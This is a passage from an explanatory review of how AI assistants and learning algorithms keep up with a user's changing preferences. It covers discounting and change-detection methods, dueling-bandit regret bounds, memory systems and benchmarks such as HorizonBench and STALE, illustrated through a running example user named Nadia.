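If values are general standards, as Schwartz describes them, we would expect them to change more slowly than the preferences they support. The 13-week study does not test this. Seven of its 13 categories concern what Li and colleagues call value-based preferences, such as attitudes to risk, planning and achievement, but the published rates combine them with preferences about things like food. Thirteen weeks is also a short time to look for changes in values. An assistant should probably wait for evidence from several areas of Nadia's life before concluding that her values have changed.

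Asking her how long a new preference will last may not help much. Li and colleagues discuss *projection bias*, people's tendency to overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their current ones. The participants in their study also forecast their own ratings, so the data could show how large this bias is for everyday preferences.

### How much of the past to use

The simplest way to follow a changing preference is a *sliding window*, which averages the latest n observations and ignores the rest. A short window leaves a lot of noise in the average, while a long one includes observations from when the person wanted something else.

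Suppose Nadia's best level of initiative rises by 0.01 with every interaction, and each interaction gives the assistant a reading of it with a noise standard deviation of 1. The noise contributes 1/n to the squared error. The average reading in the window is about n/2 interactions old, so the estimate lags by about 0.01n/2. The expected squared error is therefore about

1/n + (0.01n/2)².

| Readings in the window | Squared error from noise | Squared error from lag | Typical error |
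|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 25 | 5.0 |

The best window has about 27 readings. While the drift continues, the typical error stays near 0.24 however long the record grows, because including older readings makes the average less accurate.

In general, if the target moves by v per interaction and the noise has standard deviation σ, the best n is (2σ²/v²)^(1/3). The typical error is then proportional to the cube root of v, so Nadia would have to change eight times more slowly for the error to halve. If each step of 0.01 went up or down at random instead of always in the same direction, the best window would be about 173 readings and the typical error about 0.11.

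*Discounting* is a smoother alternative. It multiplies the weight of every past observation by a factor γ, slightly below 1, each time a new one arrives. In the example of steady drift, a γ of about 0.93 does as well as the best window.

Both methods forget at the same rate whether or not anything has changed. *Change detection* instead keeps the whole record until recent data no longer fit it. Suppose the assistant knows Nadia's best level well, the level suddenly jumps by δ, and the assistant raises an alarm once the average reading since the jump is three standard errors from the old level. The alarm then takes about 9/δ² readings. In the running example, she loses δ²/2 points per reading until the alarm, so the total loss is about 4.5 points whatever the size of the jump. A jump of 1 takes nine readings to detect and a jump of 0.1 takes 900, but the smaller jump loses her only a hundredth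 as much per reading.

This result holds only if small errors do little harm, so it does not apply to messages that Nadia cannot take back. Detection also produces false alarms. Even if Nadia's preferences had not changed, about 0.3% of checks would cross the three-standard-error threshold by chance, and the assistant would then discard a good record.

### Regret against a moving target

Ordinary regret is a poor measure of how well an assistant tracks changing preferences. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives the example of two options, where the first always wins for the first half of the time and the second always wins after that. A learner that always picks the first option is wrong half the time, yet it has almost no regret because no fixed choice would have done better.

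*Dynamic regret* compares the learner with the best choice at each moment:

Σ ℓₜ(xₜ) − Σ minₓ ℓₜ(x).

No learner can keep this low if preferences may change without limit, since they could change just after every choice. Theorists therefore state their results in terms of how much change takes place. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, use two measures. In each round, the learner offers two of K options and sees only which one the user prefers. Let Pₜ(a, b) be the probability that she prefers a to b in round t. Then S is the number of times that any of these probabilities change, and the total variation V adds up the sizes of the changes:

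V = Σ max |Pₜ(a, b) − Pₜ₋₁(a, b)|,

where the maximum is over all pairs of options.

Suppose Nadia can get a message in the evening or the next morning, and the chance that she prefers the evening falls from 80% to 20%. If this happens overnight, S (the number of changes) is 1 and V (their total size) is 0.6. If it happens evenly over 600 days, S is 600 but V is still 0.6. S is therefore a suitable measure when preferences change suddenly, but V is better for gradual change.

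Saha and Gupta's method gives each option a weight and raises it when the option wins. After each round it also adds a small share of the total weight to every option, so that an option which has lost for years can recover quickly if Nadia's taste changes. Up to logarithmic factors, its dynamic regret over T rounds is at most

√(SKT) or V^(1/3)K^(1/3)T^(2/3),

where S here also counts the opening stretch. The researchers prove matching lower bounds, so no method can achieve a better rate in the worst case.

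The average regret per round goes to zero if Nadia changes a fixed number of times and then stays the same, but not if she keeps changing. If she changes once every L comparisons, S is about T/L, and the average regret is of the order of √(K/L) for as long as she uses the assistant. With four options and a change every 100 comparisons, this is 0.2, on a scale where the worst possible value is 0.5. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 1,600 comparisons between changes, which is more than four years at one comparison a day.

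Gradual change has the same effect. If V grows by 0.001 per comparison, the second rate gives an average of about 0.16 with four options. The cube root from the window calculation appears here too, because the learner must again balance noise against old data.

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, and they describe the worst case. In Saha and Gupta's simulations, an earlier method with no guarantee for changing preferences did nearly as well as theirs. But the lower bounds mean that no method can guarantee an assistant's errors will eventually disappear if the user's preferences keep changing.

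### When the amount of change is unknown

Saha and Gupta's method reaches the first rate only if it is given S in advance, and nobody can tell an assistant how often Nadia will change her mind in the next ten years. Without S, the bound rises to S√(KT), which is five times larger when S is 25.

Kleine Buening and Saha's method, ANACONDA, does not need this number. It keeps a list of options that still look good, compares random pairs from the list, and drops an option once another has beaten it by clearly more than chance would explain. An option dropped last year may be the best today, so at random times the method brings all the options back for a short trial. When the list is empty, it treats her preferences as having changed and starts again.

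The trials become rarer as a stable period goes on. On day 900 of such a period, with one comparison a day, the chance of scheduling a trial with a nominal length of four comparisons is 1 in 60. Nadia will occasionally have to see a briefing format that she rejected long ago, so that the system can find out whether she still dislikes it.

ANACONDA's regret is at most about K√(ST), where S now counts only changes in which option is best. This is a more sensible count than Saha and Gupta's. If Nadia's favourite format stays the same while her second and third choices swap every day, their S grows by one a day but the new S stays at zero.

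Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, ask whether a learner can ignore even more changes. They count a shift as significant only when every option has built up a substantial shortfall over some period since the last significant shift. If one format stays nearly the best throughout, the assistant could keep using it, however often the top format changes.

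They prove that this is impossible in general. For example, a coin toss might decide Nadia's preferences among three formats, A, B and C, each day. On heads, she always prefers A to C, and she very slightly prefers A to B and B to C. On tails, these preferences reverse. B is almost as good as the best format every day, so an assistant that always chose B would have almost no regret. But over many days, each format in a pair wins about half the time, so the assistant can't learn from the comparisons that B is the safe choice. Every method has an average regret of at least 1/8 per round in some environment of this kind.

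This does not contradict ANACONDA's guarantee, because the best option in the example changes on about half of all days, and the bound is too weak to guarantee anything when there are that many changes.

Suk and Agarwal also show when the more lenient count works. At every moment, there must be a ranking of the options such that, if A ranks above B and B above C, the margin of A over C is at least as large as the margins of A over B and B over C, and no larger than their sum. In the example, A beats C by far more than that sum. The logistic model, which most preference learning uses, meets both conditions, but a person's preferences may not. Nadia might be certain when two briefings differ only in length but waver when they also differ in layout.

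When the conditions hold, the method achieves a regret of about √(KLT) without knowing L, the number of significant shifts. The full bound also contains the cube of log T. With four options, ten shifts and the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound falls below the worst possible regret only after about 36 billion comparisons. These results show which kinds of change a learner can eventually handle, but they don't guarantee anything within one person's lifetime.

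### Discounting old comparisons in a language model

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, applied discounting to the training of language models. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Their version, NS-DPO, multiplies the loss for each pair by

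γ^(T−t−1),

where t is the time at which someone compared the two answers and T is the present. With γ = 0.95, a comparison from 50 steps ago has about 8% of the weight of the latest one.

Tests of NS-DPO on Llama-2-7B used simulated drift over 100 time steps. In one dataset, answers to opinion questions moved gradually from typical American responses to typical German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO correctly predicted the final preferences for more than 60% of pairs, compared with around 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could in principle learn the trend, made no meaningful difference.

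In other datasets, preferences switched suddenly from one automatic judge to another. When the switch came late and affected most pairs, NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate. In one of these datasets, the two methods did about equally well when 70% or fewer of the pairs changed, including when none did. Discounting therefore did no harm in that dataset, but it helped mainly when preferences changed much more drastically than most people's do.

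For one set of sudden switches, the researchers also calculated γ from the actual time of the switch, which an assistant would not know. Their theory similarly assumes a known limit B on the total drift. It shows that the shortfall is at most proportional to B^(1/2)n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Sixteen times as much data therefore halves the bound if B stays fixed. But if B grows in proportion to n, because the person never stops changing, the bound gets worse as data accumulate.

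For a single user, discounting by date also loses information about infrequent tasks. With a daily γ of 0.93, last year's departmental budget would have practically no weight by the time Nadia started on the next one, even if she wanted it done the same way. A better method would discount an observation by how many similar situations have come up since, or only when there is some sign that it is out of date.

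### Forgetting only where predictions fail

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) takes the second approach. It uses a small neural network to predict how a user would rate each of several candidate responses, and tracks how much evidence it has about each direction in the network's feature space. In the paper's example, one direction represents how detailed a response is and another how formal it is. If a user who liked short answers starts to want long, detailed ones, the method's uncertainty about detail should rise while its uncertainty about formality stays low.

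After each response, the method reduces its uncertainty in the direction of that response's features, g, as an ordinary learner would. It then compares the size of its prediction error with ε, a running average of its errors for that user. If the error is larger than ε, and ε is above a small minimum, it adds uncertainty back in the same direction:

A⁻¹ ← A⁻¹ + η(r − r̂)² g gᵀ.

Here A⁻¹ is the matrix that stores the uncertainty, r is the actual rating, r̂ is the predicted one, and η sets the strength of the effect. A cap prevents the uncertainty from exceeding its level before any data arrived. The method then picks the response with the highest value of

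predicted rating + γ · ε · uncertainty,

where γ sets the overall amount of exploration. It therefore explores more with users whom it has recently predicted badly.

The running average reacts quickly, since each new value is 30% of the old one plus 70% of the latest error. Suppose ε is 0.1 for Nadia, and the method predicts a rating of 0.8 but the actual rating is 0.3. Then ε jumps to 0.38, nearly quadrupling the weight on exploration. If the next two errors are 0.1 each, it falls back to about 0.13. One bad mood would cause a short burst of experiments, probably when she was least willing to tolerate them.

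The researchers tested the method on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. To simulate drift, they inverted all the ratings of some users after initial training, so that those users' favourites became their least favourites. The table shows average ratings, from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data. The greedy method keeps learning but always picks the response with the highest predicted rating.

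| Users with inverted ratings | PEARL | Greedy | No further learning | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

Continuing to learn made the largest difference. When three quarters of users had changed their preferences, a model that had stopped learning did worse than random choice. Adding uncertainty back also helped. Without this step, PEARL scored 0.616 when half of the users had inverted preferences. When preferences were stable, PEARL and the greedy method performed about equally well.

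However, Nadia lives through each interaction only once. After a single pass with half of the users inverted, PEARL led the greedy method by only 0.004, which could be due to chance. PEARL trailed by 0.013 with a quarter inverted, and led clearly, by 0.047, only with three quarters inverted.

The test also doesn't match the problem that motivates the method. Inverting every rating reverses all of a user's tastes at once, so only what the method has learned about other users stays valid. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the method can forget what it learned about some users while keeping what it learned about others, which is useful to a company with many users. It doesn't show that the method can update one of Nadia's tastes and leave the rest alone.

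For the same reason, the poor result for sliding windows (a best score of 0.560) is weak evidence about how they would perform in a personal assistant. That window held the latest 1,000 interactions of the whole population, fewer than one per user. A window over Nadia's record would hold only her data.

The theoretical argument for selective forgetting is stronger. If a preference shift affects 5 of 128 directions, and the method is about equally certain in all 128, uniform forgetting has to add roughly 25 times as much total uncertainty as selective forgetting to have the same effect on those 5. An assistant that forgot everything about Nadia whenever one taste changed would have to ask her again about many things it already knew.

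### Life events as early warnings

All these methods adapt only after a change appears in the data. An assistant that reads Nadia's mail could adapt earlier, because it would have news of her promotion before she has reacted to any of its actions in her new job.

Suppose she complains about 5% of the assistant's questions while she still wants to be asked, and 50% of them once she no longer does. In an ordinary fortnight, the assistant might put the chance of such a change at 1%. A single complaint would raise this to 9%, and the assistant could reasonably carry on as before. If she has just been promoted and the assistant instead starts from the 17.5% in the 13-week study, the same complaint raises the chance to 68%. Even if the true rate after such events is only 5%, one complaint raises the chance to 34%.

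The assistant can't tell from the promotion alone what she wants now, and her preferences may not have changed. So it should keep its old estimates but become less confident in those that the new job could plausibly affect. It could also ask her whether she still wants to approve routine replies, which would take much less of her time than months of unwanted questions.

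## How well current assistants keep up with one user over months

Nadia's assistant reads her mail, so it will receive news of her promotion within minutes. Whether that changes how it handles her suppliers depends on what it has stored about her and how it uses that information. The methods in the previous section store what they learn as numbers, while ChatGPT and many other current assistants mainly store sentences. A language model is used to select what to write down, revise and act on.

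### From history to memory

Rereading the whole record before every reply would be slow and expensive. A six-month conversation history in HorizonBench averages 163,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which Li and colleagues compare to a 400-page book. An assistant therefore works mainly from *memory entries*, stored statements about the user carried into later conversations. It makes and uses them in five steps.

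| Step | What the assistant does | Nadia's case |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Collects messages, actions and reactions | She objects when it moves a meeting |
| Write | Turns them into memory entries | "Nadia wants to approve changes" |
| Consolidate | Merges, revises or retires entries | Two years of yeses seem to confirm the entry |
| Retrieve | Picks the entries that seem relevant to the task | The supplier's letter brings up the entry |
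| Apply | Acts on them | It asks her before accepting the date |

Nothing in the supplier's letter suggests that the entry is out of date. The promotion makes a difference only if the assistant connects it with the entry, either when it consolidates or when it decides what to do.

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built a system that carries out all five steps, described in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*. It monitors a person's screen and writes entries, each with a confidence score, a decay score and the reasoning behind it. When one of the researchers kept switching between a paper and a recipe video, the system wrote that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. In a second example, the user sends such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The system retrieves the older entry, merges it with the new one into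 "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", and raises the confidence to 10. The system keeps entries whose confidence falls to zero, but ordinary searches no longer return them.

Retrieval favours recent entries. The system scores how well an entry matches the current situation, then multiplies that score by

exp(−2 · decay · age in days).

The lowest decay on the scale is 0.1. An entry with that decay keeps a quarter of its relevance after a week and 0.25% after a month, unless a revision renews it. This hardly matters in a five-day trial, but over years, entries about yearly tasks would lose almost all their relevance before the tasks came up again, as they would under any discounting by date. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the scale. It gives "Author is a Ph.D. student" a decay of 1.0 as an example of slow decay, but 1.0 is the fastest decay in the formula.

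For the last step, the researchers built an assistant called Gumbo that makes suggestions without waiting for a request. Suppose that a suggestion is useful with probability p. It brings the user B points if it is useful and takes away C₁ if it interrupts her for nothing. If she would have found it useful but never sees it, she loses C₂. Interrupting her is better on average when

p > C₁/(B + C₁ + C₂).

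With B = 1, C₁ = 0.2 and C₂ = 0, the threshold is about 17%. A language model estimates all these numbers from the memory entries. But the formula treats each suggestion separately, and too many passed the threshold at once, so the researchers had to add a limit of one suggestion per minute. The running example avoids this problem by making the burden grow with the square of the assistant's initiative.

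To test the entries, 18 people let the system read 200 of their emails and judged 76% of its entries correct. Versions without retrieval, or without both retrieval and revision, did about as well, at 73% and 74%. The full system's advantage was in its confidence scores. Shaikh and colleagues measured these with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct entry, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Retrieval reduced the score from 0.36 to 0.17, but giving every entry a confidence of 76% would have scored 0.18.

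Five other people let the system watch their screens for five days. Of its entries, 79% were correct, but its Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% confidence every time. The score was poor because the system was underconfident, which is safer than overconfidence in an assistant that acts on its entries. Both tests checked entries soon after the system wrote them and did not measure whether they stayed correct.

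### Learning which entries to use

VARS, the system presented in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026), learns which stored preferences to retrieve without changing their wording. It stores each preference as a card with a condition and an action, such as "when solving algebra, show each step". The small model that writes the cards finds 97.5% of the preferences in a conversation, but only 38% of what it extracts is a real preference, so choosing among the cards matters a great deal.

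VARS represents each card by a list of numbers v and the user by a list z. It ranks the cards for a request by

relevance to the request + z · v.

The user's list has a long-term part that carries over between sessions and a short-term part that starts from zero each session and fades as the session goes on. VARS updates both parts using the user's next message. Words like "thanks" count in favour of the cards VARS just used, and words like "redo" count against them. Nadia would not have to rate anything, and a bad mood would mostly affect one session.

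In tests with simulated users, VARS completed about as many tasks as a strong system that writes reflections after each session, with fewer time-outs and less effort from the user. But each simulated user had the same preferences in every session, so the tests don't show whether the long-term part of VARS can follow a lasting change in preferences.

One of its rules suggests it would do so slowly. A complaint may mean that VARS chose the wrong card, or only that it wrote a poor reply, so VARS scales each update by how likely it is that the choice was at fault. It multiplies the effect of a strong complaint by 0.2 if it had a closely matching card, and by 0.9 if it had none. An outdated card can match a request as closely as a current one, so when Nadia objects to yet another question about a supplier, her objection would count for less than a quarter of what it would if the assistant had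 no card on the subject.

### Overwriting an old entry or keeping it

When new information conflicts with an old entry, some memory systems delete the entry. Zhang and Wang (2026) object in *TSUBASA* that this also erases the record of how and why the person changed. Their system can add an entry, update one, ignore the new information, or reconcile the two. A reconciled entry reads like "The user previously preferred X, but as of [Date], prefers Y", which keeps the old preference available in case the new one was temporary. The system also replaces words like "yesterday" with calendar dates, because such words soon lose their meaning in storage.

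Some entries also need a limit on when they apply. *HabitusMem* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes jasmine tea and buys some as a present for her sister, which is weak evidence of what she wants for herself that weekend. The paper compares plain-text entries with entries that have separate fields for scope and for withdrawn preferences. The structured version recorded a withdrawal in all ten of its memories, and the plain version in none. Yet the assistant correctly answered only one of ten questions about the withdrawn preference with the structured memories, and none with the plain ones.

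ChatGPT has moved from saving notes on request towards revising them continuously. From April 2024, it saved memories when a user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. These notes tended to go out of date. A year later, OpenAI added a background process, "dreaming", that draws on past chats without waiting for a request. In June 2026, it released a version that also revises entries as time passes (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*). After the trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT has stored, correct it, and say which topics it should bring up.

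OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT carries facts forward, follows preferences and accounts for the passage of time, and reports that the new version does better on all three. An assistant can tell from the date alone that an entry about a trip has expired. But Nadia's wish to approve every message has no end date, so to revise that entry, the assistant has to work out what her new job might mean for it.

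### Predicting what one person will do

If an assistant has a good picture of someone, it should be able to predict what she does next. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, tested this kind of prediction on a month of phone use by 20 people. A model turned screenshots from 1,800 hours of screen time into descriptions of more than 360,000 actions. Their predictor, LongNAP, reasons about what the person is doing, uses that reasoning to search its notes on her past behaviour, and then predicts her next few actions. Training it needs no ratings from her, because its predictions can be compared with what she does next. Another language model scores their similarity from 0 to 1, and LongNAP saves the reasoning that led to good predictions.

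LongNAP scored at least 0.5 on 17.1% of its predictions, and on 26% of those in which it was highly confident. Its average score was 39% higher than that of the best model that relied on prompting alone. A prediction can score above 0.5 and still contain many mistakes. In one illustration, a person switches between a cricket match and a page of experimental results, and a predicted sequence that includes both activities but gets most of the individual clicks wrong scores 0.52. Given thousands of possible actions, 17.1% is a strong result, but an assistant that acted on every prediction would usually do the wrong thing.

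Predicting behaviour also differs from knowing what someone wants. In one of the paper's examples, a person snoozes the alarm three times in a row. A good predictor would predict a fourth snooze, although the person may well wish to get up. Similarly, correctly predicting that Nadia will say yes next time doesn't show whether she wanted to be asked.

JARVIS-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues built from the logs of 42 people, measures preferences more directly. With no information about the person, the models they tested chose the right answer out of four 34.8% of the time on average. Guessing would give 25%, and the models presumably did better because some preferences are common. The full log raised the average to 47.2%, and adding a profile of the person raised it another 3.5 points. Several weeks of logs therefore improved the models' answers much more than people's descriptions of themselves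 did.

The researchers also gave the models a deliberately vague summary of each person's survey answers. Even then the best model, GPT-6 Astra, reached only 73.2%. Newer models usually did better, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.9% in this condition, compared with 64.5% for the older Opus 4.5.

An assistant that has learned a preference must also act on it at the right time. Zhang and colleagues tested how well ten models, including GPT-5 but none of the newest ones, could identify which of 254 moments were ones when the person would have welcomed help. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of these moments and raises few false alarms. The best model scored 70.5% from text. A program that always offered help would score 61%, because people had wanted it at 111 of the 254 moments, and four of the ten models did no better.

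### How HorizonBench tests for outdated preferences

JARVIS-Bench does not test whether a model detects that someone has changed. Real conversations are poorly suited to such a test because nobody knows exactly when a preference changed or what the right answer would be now. For HorizonBench, Li and colleagues therefore first generated a sequence of preferences for each simulated user, then had language models write six months of conversations to fit it.

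The generator links related preferences, so a change in diet can also affect the choice of restaurants. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, a rate within the range found in the 13-week study of real people. Each change moves two to five linked preferences to clearly different values. A short conversation mentions the event without stating the new preferences. Later conversations follow the new preferences and sometimes express them.

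One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she likes comforting replies that tell stories. Several events follow, including a fire at the restaurant and a national award, and by November she prefers step-by-step plans. In December, she is nervous about a radio debate the next day and asks for "a confidence jolt". The correct reply gives her three steps. One of the four wrong replies tells her a story, the kind of reply she would have liked in September.

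Including the old preference among the answers helps to distinguish a model that has forgotten everything about Mei Ling from one that remembers September but has missed the change. The second is more likely to pick the story. If errors fell evenly on the four wrong replies, 25% would land on the outdated one.

The researchers gave each question to five models without the history and kept it only if all five got it wrong, which left 4,245 of 45,006 questions. In 59% of these, the preference had changed.

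Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models, answering 52.8% of questions correctly, while the average across models was 26.3%. On average, 29.2% of wrong answers gave an outdated preference, and the share was above 25% for every model. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

These effects are consistent but small. When the models erred, they mostly chose preferences that the user had not held at the start, and they answered only 27.9% of questions correctly when nothing had changed. Much of the difficulty therefore has nothing to do with change. The tendency to choose the outdated reply also depends heavily on which model wrote the conversations.

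| Model that wrote the conversations | Questions | Errors that chose the outdated preference | Accuracy on changed minus unchanged preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 981 | 38.2% | −2.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | 25.7% | −2.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | 24.6% | −2.5 points |

The share of errors in which assistants chose the outdated preference exceeds 25% mainly because of o3's conversations, which supplied fewer than a quarter of the questions. In the other two sets of conversations, assistants chose the outdated preference about as often as any other wrong reply. The gap in accuracy is more convincing evidence of a failure to update, because it is similar across all three sets.

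Shortening the conversations did not help with changed preferences. When Li and colleagues asked about preferences that users had expressed within the past two weeks, accuracy on unchanged preferences rose slightly, but models now chose the outdated reply in 47.7% of their errors. Clearer wording also made little difference in HorizonBench, where average accuracy was 27.9% when users stated their preferences explicitly and 26.4% when they only hinted at them. In contrast, *RealPref*, another benchmark from 2026, is based on the view that indirect expression is a main source of difficulty, and varies how people express their preferences over long histories.

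### When the relevant conversations are enough for people but not for models

Models might fail because the important conversation is buried among more than a hundred others. To rule this out, Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and cut the histories down to the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference. They tested two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. In a further condition, the user adds one sentence to the conversation about the event, saying that her preference has changed and what it is now.

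| What the model reads | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

It seems that the models often failed to work out from an event what the user would now want. Removing the irrelevant material didn't help, so finding the relevant material was not the main problem. Adding a sentence that named the user's new value raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. A paraphrase that never named the value worked nearly as well, so the models weren't just matching words.

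Even when the change was stated, GPT-6 Astra got half of the questions wrong, so part of the failure must come after the model has the information, when it chooses a reply. It could usually recognize a reply's style, identifying the intended one 81.6% of the time when it read single replies without any history.

The last row of the table matters most for an assistant that relies on memory entries. For that row, each model took notes on the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any changed preference and the reason for it. Both models then did worse with their notes than with the conversations, and chose the outdated preference more often. If a model misses an inference when it writes an entry, the inference is hard to make later because the entry leaves out the details that supported it.

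Assistants keep up with a change in preference more easily when the user states it. In a test from *When Context Changes* (2026), a user changes her preferred learning style from visual to reading, and later mentions that visual was an earlier choice and "no longer current". A Qwen model gave the old answer 14.8% of the time, and 36.7% when such a mention was closer to the question. GPT-4o never gave the old answer, but it answered only 24.6% of questions correctly on HorizonBench, where the user usually doesn't state the change.

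### Why searching the history misses the event

Many assistants search a long history for the passages most similar to the current request. One common method, BM25, looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. Dense retrieval turns the request and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then finds the passages whose lists are closest to the request's.

Neither method is likely to work for Mei Ling's request. "Confidence jolt" shares no words with a conversation about an award and is not especially close to it in meaning. They are connected because the award changed the kind of encouragement she wants. The September conversation in which she asked for more stories looks much more relevant because it is also about emotional support.

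Li and colleagues could measure how often a search finds the right conversation, since their generator records which conversation contains each event. BM25, a keyword search method, found it for 18.5% of questions, compared with the 22.1% expected from picking passages at random. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 52.1% of questions about changed preferences correctly when it had the full history. It scored between 40% and 42% when it read only the ten passages that a search returned, and 42.8% when it read the ten most recent passages instead.

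A memory system that writes its entries in advance avoids this kind of search, but GPT-4.1 scored about the same with Mem0, a widely used example (19.9%), as with the full history (19.3%). The test with only the relevant conversations showed that better retrieval alone would not be enough for the newer models either.

### How much the HorizonBench scores mean

The scores do not estimate how often a real assistant would be wrong, because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models all got wrong without seeing the history. A model that had similar preferences to those five and ignored the history would therefore score close to zero, well below the 20% expected from guessing. Ten of the 25 models scored below 20%. Average accuracy rose by 11.9 points when the researchers also included questions that only three or four of the five models had got wrong.

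The filter could also explain part of the puzzle with GPT-6 Astra. If a model favors one style of reply for everyone, the filter selects users who want a different one. The model might then correctly infer what these users want and still choose the reply it rates higher. Nobody has yet distinguished this from a failure to infer what they want.

The comparison with people is also limited. For 60 questions, three annotators tried to infer the new preference from the life event. The majority chose the intended answer 86.7% of the time, which suggests that most of the changes make sense to people. With 60 questions, the true rate could be between about 76% and 93%. The annotators also had an easier task than the models. They saw the relevant conversation, the preference in question and its earlier value, so they could probably guess that it had changed.

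On the 42 questions where all three annotators chose the intended answer, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3% with the full history and Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2%. Ambiguous questions therefore explain some of Gemini's errors but few of GPT-6 Astra's.

The users are simulated, which affects what counts as a correct answer. In HorizonBench, a language model invented both the event behind each change and the one new value that results. Real events seldom settle what someone now wants, so the best response would often be to ask the user, but the five fixed replies to each question don't allow that.

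### Knowing about a change and acting on it

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether models can detect a change in someone's circumstances and also use it. In one example, a user says that she cycles to work every day. Months later, she mentions that she has broken her leg playing basketball, but says nothing about cycling. The researchers wrote 400 such scenarios with the help of language models, had experts check them, and hid the two relevant conversations among unrelated ones. They then asked three kinds of question:

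- A direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question with an outdated assumption, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
- An ordinary request that mentions neither fact, such as a commute plan for the week.

The table shows some of the results, averaged over changes that affect a fact directly and changes that affect it through another fact, like the broken leg. The last two columns both use GPT-4o-mini, a small model, with different memory systems. Chao and colleagues developed one of them, CUPMem.

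| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | LightMem | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 80.5% | 22.0% | 37.0% | 90.0% |
| Outdated assumption | 22.0% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary request | 63.0% | 23.0% | 15.5% | 37.5% |
| All | 55.2% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without a memory system, usually answered correctly when asked directly about the change. But when a question assumed the old situation, it usually answered as if that situation still held. This is a serious weakness in an assistant, because people's requests are full of assumptions. If Nadia's deputy writes "Since Nadia approves all supplier dates, please send her this one", such a model would probably comply, even if it had the evidence that she no longer wants to approve them.

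Indirect changes, which affect a fact only through another fact, were harder in every kind of question. For example, a promotion might change how Nadia wants her mail handled. Gemini's accuracy on direct questions fell from 92% to 69% when the change was indirect.

Chao and colleagues traced where LightMem went wrong. When it stored the new conversation, the old entry was among the three most similar ones in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of these old entries as needing an update. Its search later returned the new evidence about three quarters of the time for the first two kinds of question. When the question contained the outdated assumption, LightMem still answered wrongly in 99% of those cases, because it had both facts without establishing which one was current.

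CUPMem makes this decision when new information arrives. It looks for old entries on the same subject and on subjects that the change might affect. For example, if the user breaks a leg, it checks entries about commuting. It then keeps each entry, marks it as outdated, replaces it, or marks the current state as unknown. When it answers, it treats outdated entries only as history. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gain was smallest for ordinary requests, where Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, still scored much higher.

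Every scenario in STALE contains a change, which weakens the result. A memory system that was too quick to declare entries outdated would lose no points on this test, but it would annoy a real user by forgetting things that are still true. HorizonBench would be a useful check, because 41% of its questions concern unchanged preferences. Some of the changes in STALE are also less certain than the scoring implies. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland finds a scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The answer marked correct is that the user has moved away, but the user could equally well be on holiday.

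An assistant can have a correct memory and still behave incorrectly. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a method that checks a draft reply against recorded changes and repairs it before the user sees it. The method raised the score on a strict version of STALE from 68.6% to 73.6%, mostly through better answers to ordinary requests. It also helped on HorizonBench questions when the researchers supplied a memory that already stated the change. It brought no gain on a harder set of cases the researchers wrote.

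CUPMem's fourth option, marking the current state as unknown, seems the most suitable after an event like Nadia's promotion. The mark would show the assistant what to ask her, and the assistant could then store her answer as an explicit statement, which current models handle much better than a change they have to infer.

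## Why an early misreading can last

An assistant will mark one of Nadia's preferences as unknown only if it has a reason to doubt what it believes. A promotion might give it one, but ordinary days may not. The assistant acts on its beliefs, and its actions determine which evidence it receives. Since its second week, Nadia's assistant has asked before acting, and she has said yes hundreds of times, as it would expect from a user who likes to be asked. A misreading can last for years in this way, even if the assistant remembers everything and reasons correctly.

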